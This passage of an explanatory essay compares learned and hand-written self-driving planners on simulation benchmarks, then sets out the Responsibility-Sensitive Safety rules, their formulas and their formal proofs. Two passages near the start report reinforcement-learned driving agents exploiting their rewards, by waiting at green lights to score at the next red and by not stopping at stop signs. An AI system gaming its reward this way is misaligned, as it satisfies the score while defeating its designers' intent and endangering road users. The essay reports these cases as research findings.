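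Learned planners have improved a great deal since then. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a network drives in simulation and learns from a numerical reward instead of copying people. Earlier reward designs added up many terms and often used a hand-written planner to compute them. One such reward taught the car to wait at green lights, because it could collect easy points by standing still at the next red. CaRL rewarded almost only progress along the route and reduced the reward when the car committed an infraction. On CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns, increasing the training from 10 million to 300 million samples, with larger batches, raised the driving score from 31 to 64. On nuPlan, CaRL scored within two points of PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic and took 14 milliseconds per step, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed.

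Planners that learn by imitation have particular difficulty with reactive traffic, which behaves differently from the recordings in their training data. *CarPLAN* (2026) describes one that scores 91.4 with non-reactive traffic and 84.6 with reactive traffic. Reactive scores also need careful interpretation, because even a replay of the human driver's recorded path scores only 80.3. The replay can't respond when the simulated cars do something new.

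One purely learned planner, GIGAFLOW, has overtaken PDM-Closed. It learned by self-play, with many copies of the network driving among one another, and was not trained on nuPlan's data. It scores 93.8 with reactive traffic in the table compiled by Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) in *Mosaic*, but it is closed-source, which makes the result hard to reproduce. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners similarly, but these scored below GIGAFLOW on two other benchmarks. They attribute the gap partly to cars that exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

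| Planner | How it chooses a path | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | hand-written | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Look's best planner on this test | hand-written | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned by imitation | 89.9 | 82.4 |
| CaRL | learned by reinforcement | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned by self-play | not given | 93.8 |
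| Diffusion Planner with refinement | learned, then rules | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| Mosaic | learned and hand-written | 95.6 | 94.2 |

The trend among purely learned planners seems largely to fit Sutton's bitter lesson. In 2023 the best one in the comparison trailed PDM-Closed by twenty points in reactive traffic, and by 2025 the gap had closed. Planners that also use rules still have the highest scores in the table. Diffusion Planner gains more than ten points in reactive traffic when rules refine its output. Mosaic runs PDM-Closed alongside a learned planner that already includes some rule-based processing. It rejects any proposal that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds, then follows the best remaining one. Without the rejection step, at-fault collisions rose from 16 to 40.

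These combined scores don't measure how good the learned part is on its own. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) leaves such planners out of its comparison because their results may reflect both the network and the correction that follows it. For the same reason, the scores are not evidence that learning works better than rules, or worse.

### Rare situations

Hand-written planners fail in unusual situations, as their critics expect. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, a set of nuPlan scenes altered to include construction zones, crashed cars, jaywalkers and similar hazards. PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42. It handled jaywalkers worse than the simpler formula it is built on, because it looked only two seconds ahead when evaluating possible speeds.

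But the best overall score in that study was 42. In the later comparison by Le Large and colleagues, two purely learned planners trained by imitation, Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive, scored 25 and 37 on interPlan. Neither CaRL nor GIGAFLOW appears with an interPlan score.

Many of PDM-Closed's failures come from particular design choices. *RAD-LAD* points out that PDM-Closed picks its route once, at the start, and cannot change lanes, so a blocked lane leaves it stuck. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues built a planner that searches for a new route at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, and temporarily relaxes some rules when the way is blocked. With these changes, it significantly outperformed PDM-Closed on the harder tests. The researchers conclude that much of the difficulty in these benchmarks is geometric, and that a smaller part requires interpreting ambiguous scenes. The changes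 also illustrate the critics' complaint, since engineers had to find each weakness and write the code to fix it.

A larger test, set in work zones, gave a similar result. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 2,201 usable scenes from dashcam videos from 17 American cities. With non-reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scored 53.0, while three learned planners scored between 17.7 and 32.7. One of the three, PLUTO, scored 57.5 when rules helped select its path. All the planners did poorly and failed to make the lane changes that temporary lanes require. The learned planners had trained on ordinary driving, and the study suggests that they would benefit from more examples of work zones. For now, the results are evidence against the idea that imitation handles unfamiliar roads better than rules do.

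In CARLA, a hand-written planner called PDM-Lite beat CaRL by 73 points to 64, but this apparent win for rules deserves much less weight because PDM-Lite uses information no real car gets. Jaeger and colleagues explain that PDM-Lite receives information from the test about which kind of dangerous situation is coming, then applies a special rule for that situation.

### Results with learned perception

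On the road, a planner has to rely on a perception system that misses things. Hand-written planners might do well in nuPlan only because it gives them exact positions, and fail with noisy ones. Two studies tested this by giving UniAD's readable outputs to a different planner.

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) started with a very simple rule. The car keeps its speed unless UniAD detects an object in a corridor ahead, in which case it brakes. The corridor extends two metres to either side of the car and as far ahead as the car would travel in two seconds, or 20 metres at 10 metres per second.

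They took 14 recorded drives, trained a neural renderer to produce realistic camera images of each from new positions, and inserted another vehicle on a collision course. The other vehicle was either standing in the lane, coming head-on or crossing from the side. Without any reaction, the crash would happen after about four seconds. A run without a collision scored 5. Otherwise the score was

4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ)

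where vᵢ is the speed of impact and vᵣ the speed at which the car would have hit if it had done nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earned 2 points.

The braking rule averaged 2.65. UniAD's learned planner averaged 0.73 on its own and 1.84 with its hand-written collision-avoidance step. The difference was greatest with stationary vehicles, which the rule hit in 9.6 per cent of runs. UniAD's planner hit them in 87.8 per cent without the extra step and 34.8 per cent with it. At distances of 5 to 25 metres, UniAD detected the other vehicle in at least 83 per cent of cases in every type of scenario, so the planner was failing to use what the rest of the network had detected.

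The car still drove poorly under the braking rule, crashing in every head-on and every side scenario. The rule's overall collision rate, about 70 per cent, was no better than UniAD's with the extra step. The rule scored higher than UniAD partly because its collisions happened at lower speeds. Ljungbergh and colleagues also added the extra step to a second end-to-end system, VAD, which then slightly outscored the rule. But the step moved each point of the path separately, which sometimes steered the car into the other vehicle and made it accelerate just before impact.

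### Sixteen textbook planners

Look took the idea further by testing complete planners. He combined the four path sources with four trajectory methods and ran the resulting sixteen planners on three benchmarks. On the first and third, he froze UniAD's perception and replaced only its planner. The new planners received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and drivable-road masks, the car's own motion, and a command to go left, right or straight, but no detailed map. Like UniAD's planner, they sent six points half a second apart to the same controller, so any difference in driving came from the planner.

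The first benchmark, nuScenes, was open-loop. The best textbook planner's paths differed from the human driver's by 0.735 metres on average, compared with 0.947 metres for UniAD's. This is weak evidence that the textbook planner drives better, because open-loop scores are a poor guide to how well a planner drives. Textbook planners also start from the car's measured speed and acceleration, which improves their scores on this metric. The textbook planner collided less often than UniAD's under a strict collision test, but more often under a coarser one.

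On nuPlan, with perfect perception, the same planner scored close to PDM-Closed on Val14, as the table shows. It beat PDM-Closed on a harder set of scenarios, but other researchers had built that set from cases where PDM-Closed performed poorly.

The third benchmark, HUGSIM, is the most informative. It renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds cars that stand still, drive ahead, approach, cross, or steer straight at the test car. Its score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by an average of scores for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. Look tuned his planners on the other two benchmarks but not on HUGSIM, where he reused the nuScenes settings.

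Across 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, six of them by more than two standard errors. Seven scored lower, but only two by more than two standard errors. The best planner combined a hybrid A* path with numerical optimisation of the trajectory and scored 41.8. Choosing the best of sixteen after the fact tends to exaggerate its lead, but the lead over UniAD was 9.7 points with a standard error of only 1.4, and optimisation on an RRT* path scored nearly as high, at 41.0.

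Most of the improvement came in scenarios where a search around obstacles should help. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car 31 times and the best textbook planner hit it 13 times. The score rose almost as much in scenarios with oncoming cars, because the textbook planner compared its own position with the cars' forecast positions at each moment.

Look also separates some planning errors from perception errors. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 runs. In 31 of those 182, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so UniAD's planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment can't show whether perception or planning was the cause. Giving the planners the true positions of the cars would help separate those cases, but Look did not include that test.

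Slower driving does not seem to explain the textbook planner's gain. It did start more slowly, reaching 2.2 metres per second after one second while UniAD's planner reached 3.5. But the gain was largest, at 14.6 points, in scenarios where the two drove at similar speeds early on, and only 4.0 points where the textbook planner was much slower. Excess caution may have held the other textbook planners back. All sixteen collided less often per step than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also completed more of the route.

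The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's when another car steered toward the vehicle it was driving. UniAD's forecasts missed the other car's turn, and a planner that checks its path against a wrong forecast will approve a bad path. In some of these runs, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived, while the textbook planner drove more slowly and was hit. The textbook planner also left the route more often in turns, because UniAD's road masks often missed the branch it needed.

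The main limit on these results is that UniAD dates from 2023, and newer learned systems drive better. WA-JEPA, a 2026 model, scores 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, three points above the best textbook planner. Others have reached 48.7 and 54.7, but on different versions of the simulator or different scenarios, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Look tested only UniAD, and a textbook planner might not improve a stronger learned one. HUGSIM also inserts only cars, not cyclists or pedestrians, and doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane.

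Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a company's decision to delete its planning code proves the code was worse. Given the same noisy perception, hand-written planning methods, most of them ten or more years old, drove better than the learned planner in UniAD, a landmark end-to-end system. The hand-written planners relied on UniAD's networks to detect objects and forecast where they would go, so the result doesn't support writing a whole driving system by hand. But it does suggest that the case for learning is stronger in perception than in planning.

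### Scores and proofs

None of these results bears on whether anyone can prove a car safe, because a proof must cover every case its assumptions allow, and a benchmark score only averages over the scenarios in the test. Val14's 1,118 scenarios of fifteen seconds total less than five hours of driving. If a planner completed them all without a collision, and they were a fair sample of ordinary traffic, then at the usual 95 per cent confidence its true rate could still be as high as about one collision in 370 scenarios, or one every hour and a half of driving.

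The hand-written planners in these tests came with no proof either. PDM-Closed explicitly models how other road users move, but this is not a formal world model. It forecasts that everyone will keep the same speed and direction, which is false whenever somebody brakes or turns, so it can't support a guarantee for real traffic. A proof would need a limit on how others can move instead of a forecast. Look's textbook planners failed against cars that steered at them because they relied on a forecast that is usually right rather than on such a limit.

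When Tesla deleted its 300,000 lines of code, it gave up a way of choosing actions. Nothing in Musk's account suggests that the old code carried a safety proof. The textbook planners' benchmark wins are also irrelevant to formal models. If UniAD's planner had beaten all sixteen of them, a statement such as "this car can brake at 5 metres per second squared on a dry road" would be just as true, and a proof that relied on it would be just as strong.

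## What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires of a car

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for how much distance a car must keep and what it must do when it has too little. Their safety proof for traffic assumes limits on, for example, how hard the vehicle in front can brake.

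### A mathematical duty of care

The researchers thought test mileage was poor evidence of safety. They estimated that human driving in the United States leads to a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and they thought the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. A company would have to test-drive about 30 billion miles to show this, and start again whenever it changed its planning code.

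The goal of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a car that never causes an accident and that allows for other people's reasonable mistakes. No one can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, a car can do nothing if they steer into it, and the only sure way to avoid that position is to stay off the road.

Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, already has a standard like this. Under the duty of care, people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. A driver who prepared for the very worst from everyone couldn't drive at all, so drivers make assumptions about how badly others might reasonably behave. RSS puts numbers on those assumptions and builds on five common-sense rules:

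1. Don't run into the vehicle in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way when another driver hasn't given it.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted this reading of the law to agree with human judgement, to allow a proof that a car complies, and to permit normal driving. A car that changed lanes only when the gap was so large that nobody else had to adjust would be careful, but in most places it would block traffic. Such caution is the practical form of the vacuity problem that critics raise against formal world models.

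### The safe following distance

For one car following another in a single lane, RSS extends the simple stopping rule described earlier. It allows for a rear car that speeds up while it reacts, and for a front car that brakes harder than the rear one. Assuming that neither car reverses, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate the smallest gap from which the rear car will still stop in time:

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B)

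Here d is the distance from the rear car's front bumper to the front car's rear bumper, v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is the highest acceleration it may use during that time. It must then brake at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car. The "max" replaces a negative result with zero, which matters when the front car is much faster.

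Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres an hour, and ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. During the response time, the rear car covers 12.5 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres because it accelerates. It is then travelling at 26 metres per second and needs 84.5 metres to stop, while the front car needs 39.06 metres. The safe distance is therefore 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.06, or about 58 metres.

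Most of those 58 metres come from the difference between b and B. If the rear car also guaranteed to brake at 8, it would need only about 16 metres. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes b as the hardest comfortable braking, so the formula gives the car enough room to avoid an emergency stop. Intel, whose Mobileye division developed RSS, traces the figures of 4 and 8 to a rule of thumb from German driving schools. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* also mentions a German custom of keeping a distance in metres equal to half the speed in kilometres an hour. That would be 45 metres here, so RSS with these values requires somewhat more.

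If the front car might stop instantly, B is infinite, the last term disappears and the distance rises to about 97 metres, because the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. With cars five metres long, a lane at 25 metres per second could then carry at most about 880 cars an hour, compared with about 1,420 at the shorter distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject an infinite B because normal traffic could not flow. They want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other. The proof does not cover a front car that brakes harder than B.

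Strauss and Mitsch (2023) proved in *Slow Down, Move Over* that no distance shorter than d is safe under these assumptions, because with any smaller gap, some behaviour within the limits leads to a collision.

When two cars approach each other in the same lane, both have to stop within the gap, so RSS adds their stopping distances instead of subtracting one from the other. If each travels at 25 metres per second, with the same values for both, the safe distance is 194.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car in its proper lane brake more gently than the one driving the wrong way, which lengthens the safe distance if the correctly driving car's guaranteed braking is below 4 metres per second squared.

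### Sideways distance and the proper response

Cars can safely drive side by side with no gap along the road. RSS therefore treats a situation as dangerous only when the distance along the road and the distance across it are both too small.

To calculate the safe sideways distance, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that two cars accelerate towards each other for the whole response time and then brake sideways until neither is moving sideways. A small margin must still remain between them, because no car holds a perfectly straight line. Intel suggests a sideways acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared, sideways braking of 0.8 and a margin of 10 centimetres, with response times of one second for the self-driving car and two for anyone else. If both cars start by driving straight, the self-driving car could move 12.5 centimetres sideways and the other 50, so with the margin they need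 72.5 centimetres. Two cars two metres wide, each in the middle of a three-metre lane, have a metre between them, so they can pass.

When a situation becomes dangerous, RSS prescribes a proper response that depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. In the bicycle-lane example, if the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the cyclist at 5, the safe following distance is about 38 metres, using the same values as for the two cars above. A real system would use separate values for bicycles.

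If the cyclist pulls out when the car is 60 metres behind, the sideways distance becomes unsafe first. The following distance becomes unsafe later, when the gap has closed to 38 metres, and the car must then respond by braking. During the half-second response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than 2 metres per second squared. After that, it must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the distance is safe again. If it stops, it must not set off while the situation is still dangerous. The cyclist, in turn, must not brake harder than B.

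Now suppose the cyclist pulls out when the car is only 20 metres behind. The following distance was already too short, and only the sideways gap between them kept the two out of danger. The proper response is therefore for both to stop moving sideways towards each other. Since the car is going straight, in practice only the cyclist, who has cut in recklessly, has to act.

If the cyclist does not comply, the fifth rule applies. The car must make an evasive manoeuvre if a legal one is available. A legal manoeuvre is a planned movement that misses the cyclist, ends out of danger and respects the car's duties to everybody else. The car might brake hard, but it must not swerve into the path of another vehicle. Mobileye's *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* justifies such a rule on the grounds that human judgement "includes avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame".

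To find an evasive manoeuvre, the car assumes that the cyclist will keep accelerating or braking at the current rate. This is a forecast, much like PDM-Closed's, so the manoeuvre comes with no guarantee. But the manoeuvre can't weaken the main proof, because it has to stay within the limits that the proof uses.

Normal braking under RSS can be brief, because the safe distance shrinks quickly as the car slows. For the two cars at 25 metres per second, the safe distance falls from 58 metres to 51 when the rear car slows by one metre per second. If the rear car was a metre too close, a quarter of a second of braking is enough to restore the safe distance.

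The remaining rules cover junctions and hidden areas. At a junction, RSS gives one route priority. A driver on that route needn't slow down for a car on the side road that can still stop before the junction. But a driver with a green light must brake for a car that is stuck in the junction if there is enough distance. Where a parked bus hides part of the road, the car has to allow for someone behind the bus moving at any speed up to a reasonable limit.

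### The inductive proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to rule out what they call "butterfly effects", in which a harmless-looking action leads to a crash much later. The number of possible futures grows too fast for a planner to find these by searching far ahead, so their proof uses induction. The proof for the single-lane case has four steps.

1. A car that hasn't started moving has hit nobody from behind, and it may set off only when the situation is safe.
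2. Suppose that at some later moment the situation is safe. If it never becomes dangerous again, there can be no crash, because the gap would have to become unsafe before it reached zero.
3. If it does become dangerous, consider the first moment at which it does so. The gap has only just reached the safe distance, which is by definition long enough for the proper response to work, even if the front car brakes at B. The rear car therefore doesn't hit it.
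4. The response ends in one of two ways. Either the gap becomes safe again, or the car stops and waits until it is safe to set off. In both cases the car is back at a safe moment, and the argument starts again from step 2.

The third step depends on the formula, which is simple because B is larger than b. Once the two cars are travelling at the same speed, the front car slows faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end, and only those two moments need checking.

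The proof lets a car use only current positions and speeds to establish that it can avoid a collision. Hasuo describes each RSS rule as a condition on those positions and speeds, paired with a response. If the car starts the response while the condition holds, it will avoid a collision. The car is safe as long as some condition holds or it is carrying out a response that it began while the matching condition held.

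Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same induction to each pair of cars on a road with several lanes. They conclude that nobody will crash if everyone follows the rules, a result they call "utopia". They extend it to roads with hidden areas, provided every road user follows the rules. If only the self-driving car does, they promise just that if there is a crash, the car won't be the one that broke the rules.

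They wrote their proof for human readers. Strauss and Mitsch later used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove the single-lane cases, for cars going the same way and for cars approaching each other. When one car follows another, their proof relies on the fact that, at every moment, if both cars braked then, the rear car would stop behind the front car. They left sideways movement for later work. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends formal proofs of this kind to junctions.

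### Handling each neighbour separately

A car in traffic may have a dozen vehicles around it, and they could move in an enormous number of combinations. RSS avoids having to consider them all by treating each neighbour separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shape calculation because it involves only the lines from the car to each neighbour.

Each neighbour may set an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest. If the vehicle ahead requires the car to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, and one cutting in requires at least 3, braking at 4 satisfies both. Intel's open-source RSS library checks the car against each neighbour in turn and keeps the strictest limit for moving left, moving right and moving along the road, according to Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*.

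This works only because the researchers chose the definitions so that the limits can't contradict one another. Suppose they had added a rule that a car should speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. A car with a fast vehicle behind and a braking one ahead would then have to accelerate and brake at once. To resolve the conflict, the software would have to consider all the vehicles together, which would take much more computation, and the proof would no longer work. Junctions could cause similar conflicts, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define each car's response relative to its own route.

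### A permitted set and a chosen path

These rules limit how a car may move but don't determine where it goes. Suppose a car is 80 metres behind another and both are travelling at 25 metres per second. The distance is safe, so the rules allow any acceleration from −8 to +2 metres per second squared. The car might close the gap, hold its speed or slow down for an exit. With a gap of 50 metres, the range shrinks to between −8 and −4 once the response time is over, but the car still has to choose how hard to brake.

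In symbols, if uᵢ is the highest acceleration that neighbour i allows, the permitted set is

A = {x : −B ≤ x ≤ min(u₁, …, uₙ)}

The lower limit, −B, protects the car behind. A similar set applies to sideways movement. A planner such as PDM-Closed or UniAD's outputs a single path with a speed at each point. RSS can check whether the acceleration at the start of that path is in A, but it cannot rank the accelerations in A.

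A car can therefore obey RSS and still be useless as a driver. A car parked on an empty road never breaks a rule. Strauss and Mitsch consider a controller that accelerates as hard as it can whenever the distance is safe. They prove that its choices stay inside the permitted set, so the safety proof covers it as long as it also makes the proper response when required. It wouldn't hit the car in front, but the ride would be very uncomfortable. A planner has to choose the route, keep the ride comfortable and decide when to move at all.

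The set doesn't depend on the kind of planner. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe RSS as "agnostic to the manner in which it is implemented". If PDM-Closed and a neural network both choose to brake at 5 in the same situation, both comply or neither does. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) says the proof is manageable because neither the condition nor the response refers to how the vehicle works inside. Hasuo similarly writes that RSS is "not so much about how to drive safely" as about dividing safety into checkable conditions.

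According to Intel's *Overview*, Intel's library takes in a list of nearby objects and outputs limits on acceleration, without using the planner's path. Intel leaves the planner free to act within those limits because the planner has much more information about the surroundings and may find a better way out of a dangerous situation. The library never starts an evasive swerve, partly because it has no information about where the free space is, but it lets the planner swerve as long as the swerve respects the limits and creates no new conflict.

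Mobileye's own description makes RSS and the planner sound less separate. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Unwritten Rules of the Road* states that RSS "forms the basis" of the driving policy in its cars, because a planner that considers only reasonable worst cases has less to compute. A company can design its planner around the RSS limits, but something other than those limits still has to choose the path.

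### Obligation and permission

Deontic logic, the logic of what an agent ought to do and may do, has a precise way to express this difference. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, the basic statement is O(A), which means that the car ought to ensure A. Permission follows from it:

P(A) = not O(not A)

A car may do anything it has no obligation to avoid. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as an obligation not to drive aggressively and a permission to drive assertively. From a remark in the 2017 paper, they derive an additional rule that a car need not wait for a perfect gap to change lanes, though it may. The safety proof depends on the car meeting its obligations, not on how much it uses its permissions, so two companies could both comply with RSS and build cars with very different driving styles.

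Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also use the logic to criticise the star-shape calculation, under which a car is responsible only for collisions between itself and somebody else. A driver can also contribute to a crash between other people, for example by braking repeatedly, so that the car behind brakes too and a third car runs into that second car. In their logic, a car that could refrain from helping to cause the crash, and deliberately doesn't, has caused it. They conclude that RSS allows cars to facilitate accidents.

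Critics are right that RSS does not require a car to prevent crashes between others. But in the braking example, a crash happens only if another driver breaks the rules. If the third car had kept its safe distance and responded properly, it would have stopped in time, however often the first car braked, as long as nobody braked harder than B. The criticism therefore matters most where people follow too closely, which they do on most roads. A planner could avoid needless braking there, but RSS would not require it to.

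### The planner and sensors in the same paper

The 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues presents a design for a whole car, but RSS is only the safety rules. The paper's planner and sensing system are much more typical of the engineering of their time than the rules are.

The planner needs a manageable number of options. If it chose from ten sideways and ten forward accelerations at every step, it would have 100 choices per step and 100ᵀ sequences over T steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore replace raw accelerations with instructions a parent might give a learner driver, such as following the car ahead or overtaking the one on the left. Each instruction combines a lane position, a target speed or a target distance from another vehicle, and a level of aggressiveness. This gives the planner about 10,000 options, however far ahead it looks.

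Every tenth of a second, the planner turns these options into trajectories, perhaps ten seconds long, and picks the one with the highest estimated quality. The researchers already expected machine learning to help with the estimates. A simple score might keep the car behind a slow lorry even when there is time to overtake before the exit, whereas a learned score could take that into account.

For sensing, the researchers propose three subsystems that use different technologies and vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each one misses a real danger with probability at most p, and raises a false alarm with probability at most p. The probability that the majority makes either mistake is then at most 6cp², where c is 1 if the subsystems' errors are independent and larger if they tend to fail together. With p at one in 100,000 and c at 1, the bound is six in ten billion, below the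 researchers' target of one in a billion per hour. Engineers could then test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of driving instead of a billion.

A developer could replace all of this and keep RSS. A network trained on human driving could replace the 10,000 options, and a single network that fuses all the sensors could replace the vote. The safe distance for two cars at 25 metres per second, with the same limits on braking and acceleration, would still be 58 metres. Without the vote, though, the developer would need other evidence that the positions and speeds in the formula were accurate.

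## The model of the world inside the safety rule

A pure safety specification for one car following another might require only that the two never touch. RSS also sets a minimum gap, which is 58 metres when both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second. That figure depends on assumptions about brakes, reaction times and how cars slow down. RSS is therefore a specification with a formal world model built into it, and its safety theorem holds only where that model is true.

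For a single lane, the model is tiny. Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration α, which obey

x′ = v, v′ = α, v ≥ 0

A car's position changes at the rate v, its speed changes at the rate α, and it never reverses. The model otherwise uses only the limits B, a and b and the response time ρ from the safe-distance formula. It leaves out tyres, weather and drivers. On wider roads, RSS adds lanes, routes with priority, and limits on what may be hidden behind obstacles such as a parked bus.

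Hasuo compares the safety proof's assumptions about other people to a contract. The proof assumes that other vehicles behave responsibly, and a second argument has to show that the car does too, so that others can assume the same of it.

### Norms and facts

Some of the assumptions in RSS are norms about how people ought to behave. A driver on a side road ought to give way, and a driver who fails to do so hasn't shown that the norm is wrong. Others are factual claims, such as the claim that a car can brake at 4 metres per second squared. If the brakes can't do that, no regulator can make the claim true. Most of the assumptions have both a normative and a factual side.

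| Assumption | As a norm | As a factual claim |
|---|---|---|
| Right of way | who must yield | the others do yield |
| Front car's hardest braking, B | braking harder is unreasonable | the front car doesn't brake harder |
| Rear car's guaranteed braking, b | it must brake at least this hard | its brakes, tyres and road allow it |
| Response time, ρ | it must respond this quickly | its sensors, computer and brakes can |
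| Speed of hidden road users | going faster is unreasonable | nobody hidden is going faster |
| Lane geometry | none | the lanes in the software match the road |
| Perception | none | positions and speeds are correct |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the rear car assume that the front car won't brake harder than the limit B, even if it physically could, and they forbid a self-driving car from braking harder than B. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) notes that human drivers likewise don't expect the car ahead to brake like a race car, and suggests tuning such limits to what each society expects.

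Suppose the front car in the 58-metre example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. It stops in about 31 metres rather than 39, so the rear car needs a gap of 66 metres. Even if the rear car follows RSS exactly, it hits the front car at about 8 metres per second. A court using the norm would still find the front driver at fault, but the theorem no longer applies because one of its premises was false.

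Hasuo excludes the case in which a comet hits the front car and stops it instantly, which is nobody's fault, and observes that this has the same logical form as excluding a reckless cut-in, since the car behind isn't responsible in either case. Treating the two alike is reasonable for assigning blame, but it doesn't help estimate how often cars will crash, because reckless cut-ins are common, unlike comet strikes.

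Defensible choices of norms can also give safe distances that differ by nearly a factor of two. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, includes a model of a competent driver. According to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), this driver reacts in 0.75 seconds, brakes comfortably at 4 metres per second squared and at most at 6, and assumes that the other car brakes at no more than 7. With both cars at 25 metres per second and the same acceleration limit as before, the RSS formula gives a safe distance of 62 metres if the rear car must brake at no less than the comfortable rate, and 33 metres if it must brake at the maximum rate.

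The engineering standards body IEEE published standard 2846 in 2022. It lists a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users might reasonably be expected to do, and a 2025 amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user. Separate guidance covers how to apply the assumptions and choose their values. IEEE's working group notes that complying with this guidance does not guarantee that the overall system is safe.

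Engineers can also take the values from traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) expresses the assumptions as upper bounds, for example on another vehicle's speed or on how far it drifts within its lane, and derives the bounds from recorded driving. Recordings are good evidence of what people usually do, but they can't show that nobody will exceed a bound in the future, and the theorem requires the bounds to hold every time.

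### A car that keeps its distance and still crashes

The braking rate b is even more plainly a norm and a factual claim at once, because it concerns the self-driving car's own machinery. Suppose worn tyres or overheated brakes mean that the rear car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, while its software still uses 4. The distance it really needs is

12.5 + 0.25 + 26² / (2 × 3) − 39.06 ≈ 86 metres

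At 58 metres, the rear car is keeping the distance the rule requires, but it is 28 metres too close if the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Even if the rear car responds on time and brakes as hard as it can, it hits the stationary front car at 13 metres per second, or 47 kilometres an hour.

Under a literal reading of RSS, the rear car is responsible because it braked at only 3 m/s² when the proper response required at least 4 m/s². But once the danger arose, the car could not have braked that hard. The requirement protects the people ahead only if the car can meet it.

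A slippery road doesn't always defeat the guarantee. If neither car can brake at more than 3 m/s², the front car takes 104 metres to stop, and a gap of about 21 metres is enough. The guarantee can fail when the rear car has lost braking power and the front car hasn't, or when the obstacle is stationary. Behind a stationary car, a slippery road raises the required distance from 97 metres to 125.

Other factual errors can also make the calculated distance too short. A response time of one second instead of half a second raises the 58 metres to 78. The original formula assumes the car switches to full braking instantly, which real brakes can't do. Mobileye's follow-up paper, *Vision Zero* (2019), extended the theory to other braking profiles, including one in which the force builds up smoothly. If braking increased at 12.65 metres per second cubed, the limit in the UN's driver model, the car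 would take about a third of a second to reach 4 metres per second squared and would need roughly 4 more metres.

### What the theorem prover checked

Strauss and Mitsch formalized RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that rejects any step relying on an unstated assumption, which makes the world model unusually easy to inspect. They modeled the traffic as a hybrid program, which alternates between instantaneous decisions and continuous motion. In each round, each car takes any acceleration that RSS allows at that moment, and then both cars move according to the equations above for at most the response time.

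The program leaves the exact accelerations and the number of rounds open, so one proof covers every controller that stays within the limits. The proof requires the cars to start in the right order and at a safe distance, and b to be smaller than B. Other proofs need similar conditions. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves that a neural controller avoids collisions on a single lane, but it excludes starting positions from which no controller could avoid a crash.

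Strauss and Mitsch left out tyre friction, so their theorem covers cars that brake exactly as hard as the controller commands. With friction included, the equations of motion would no longer have had a simple exact solution, and the proof would have needed more advanced methods.

To find out how such a model behaves in practice, they turned it into code that could run in a simulation. They started from a definite controller, the hard-accelerating one described earlier, and translated it into Python with a translation they had also proved correct. (That last proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.)

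Because of these links, a safety proof for the general model also covers the Python code. They also mean that if code from a model not yet proved safe causes a crash in simulation, the same crash must be possible in the model, so the engineers know the model needs repair.

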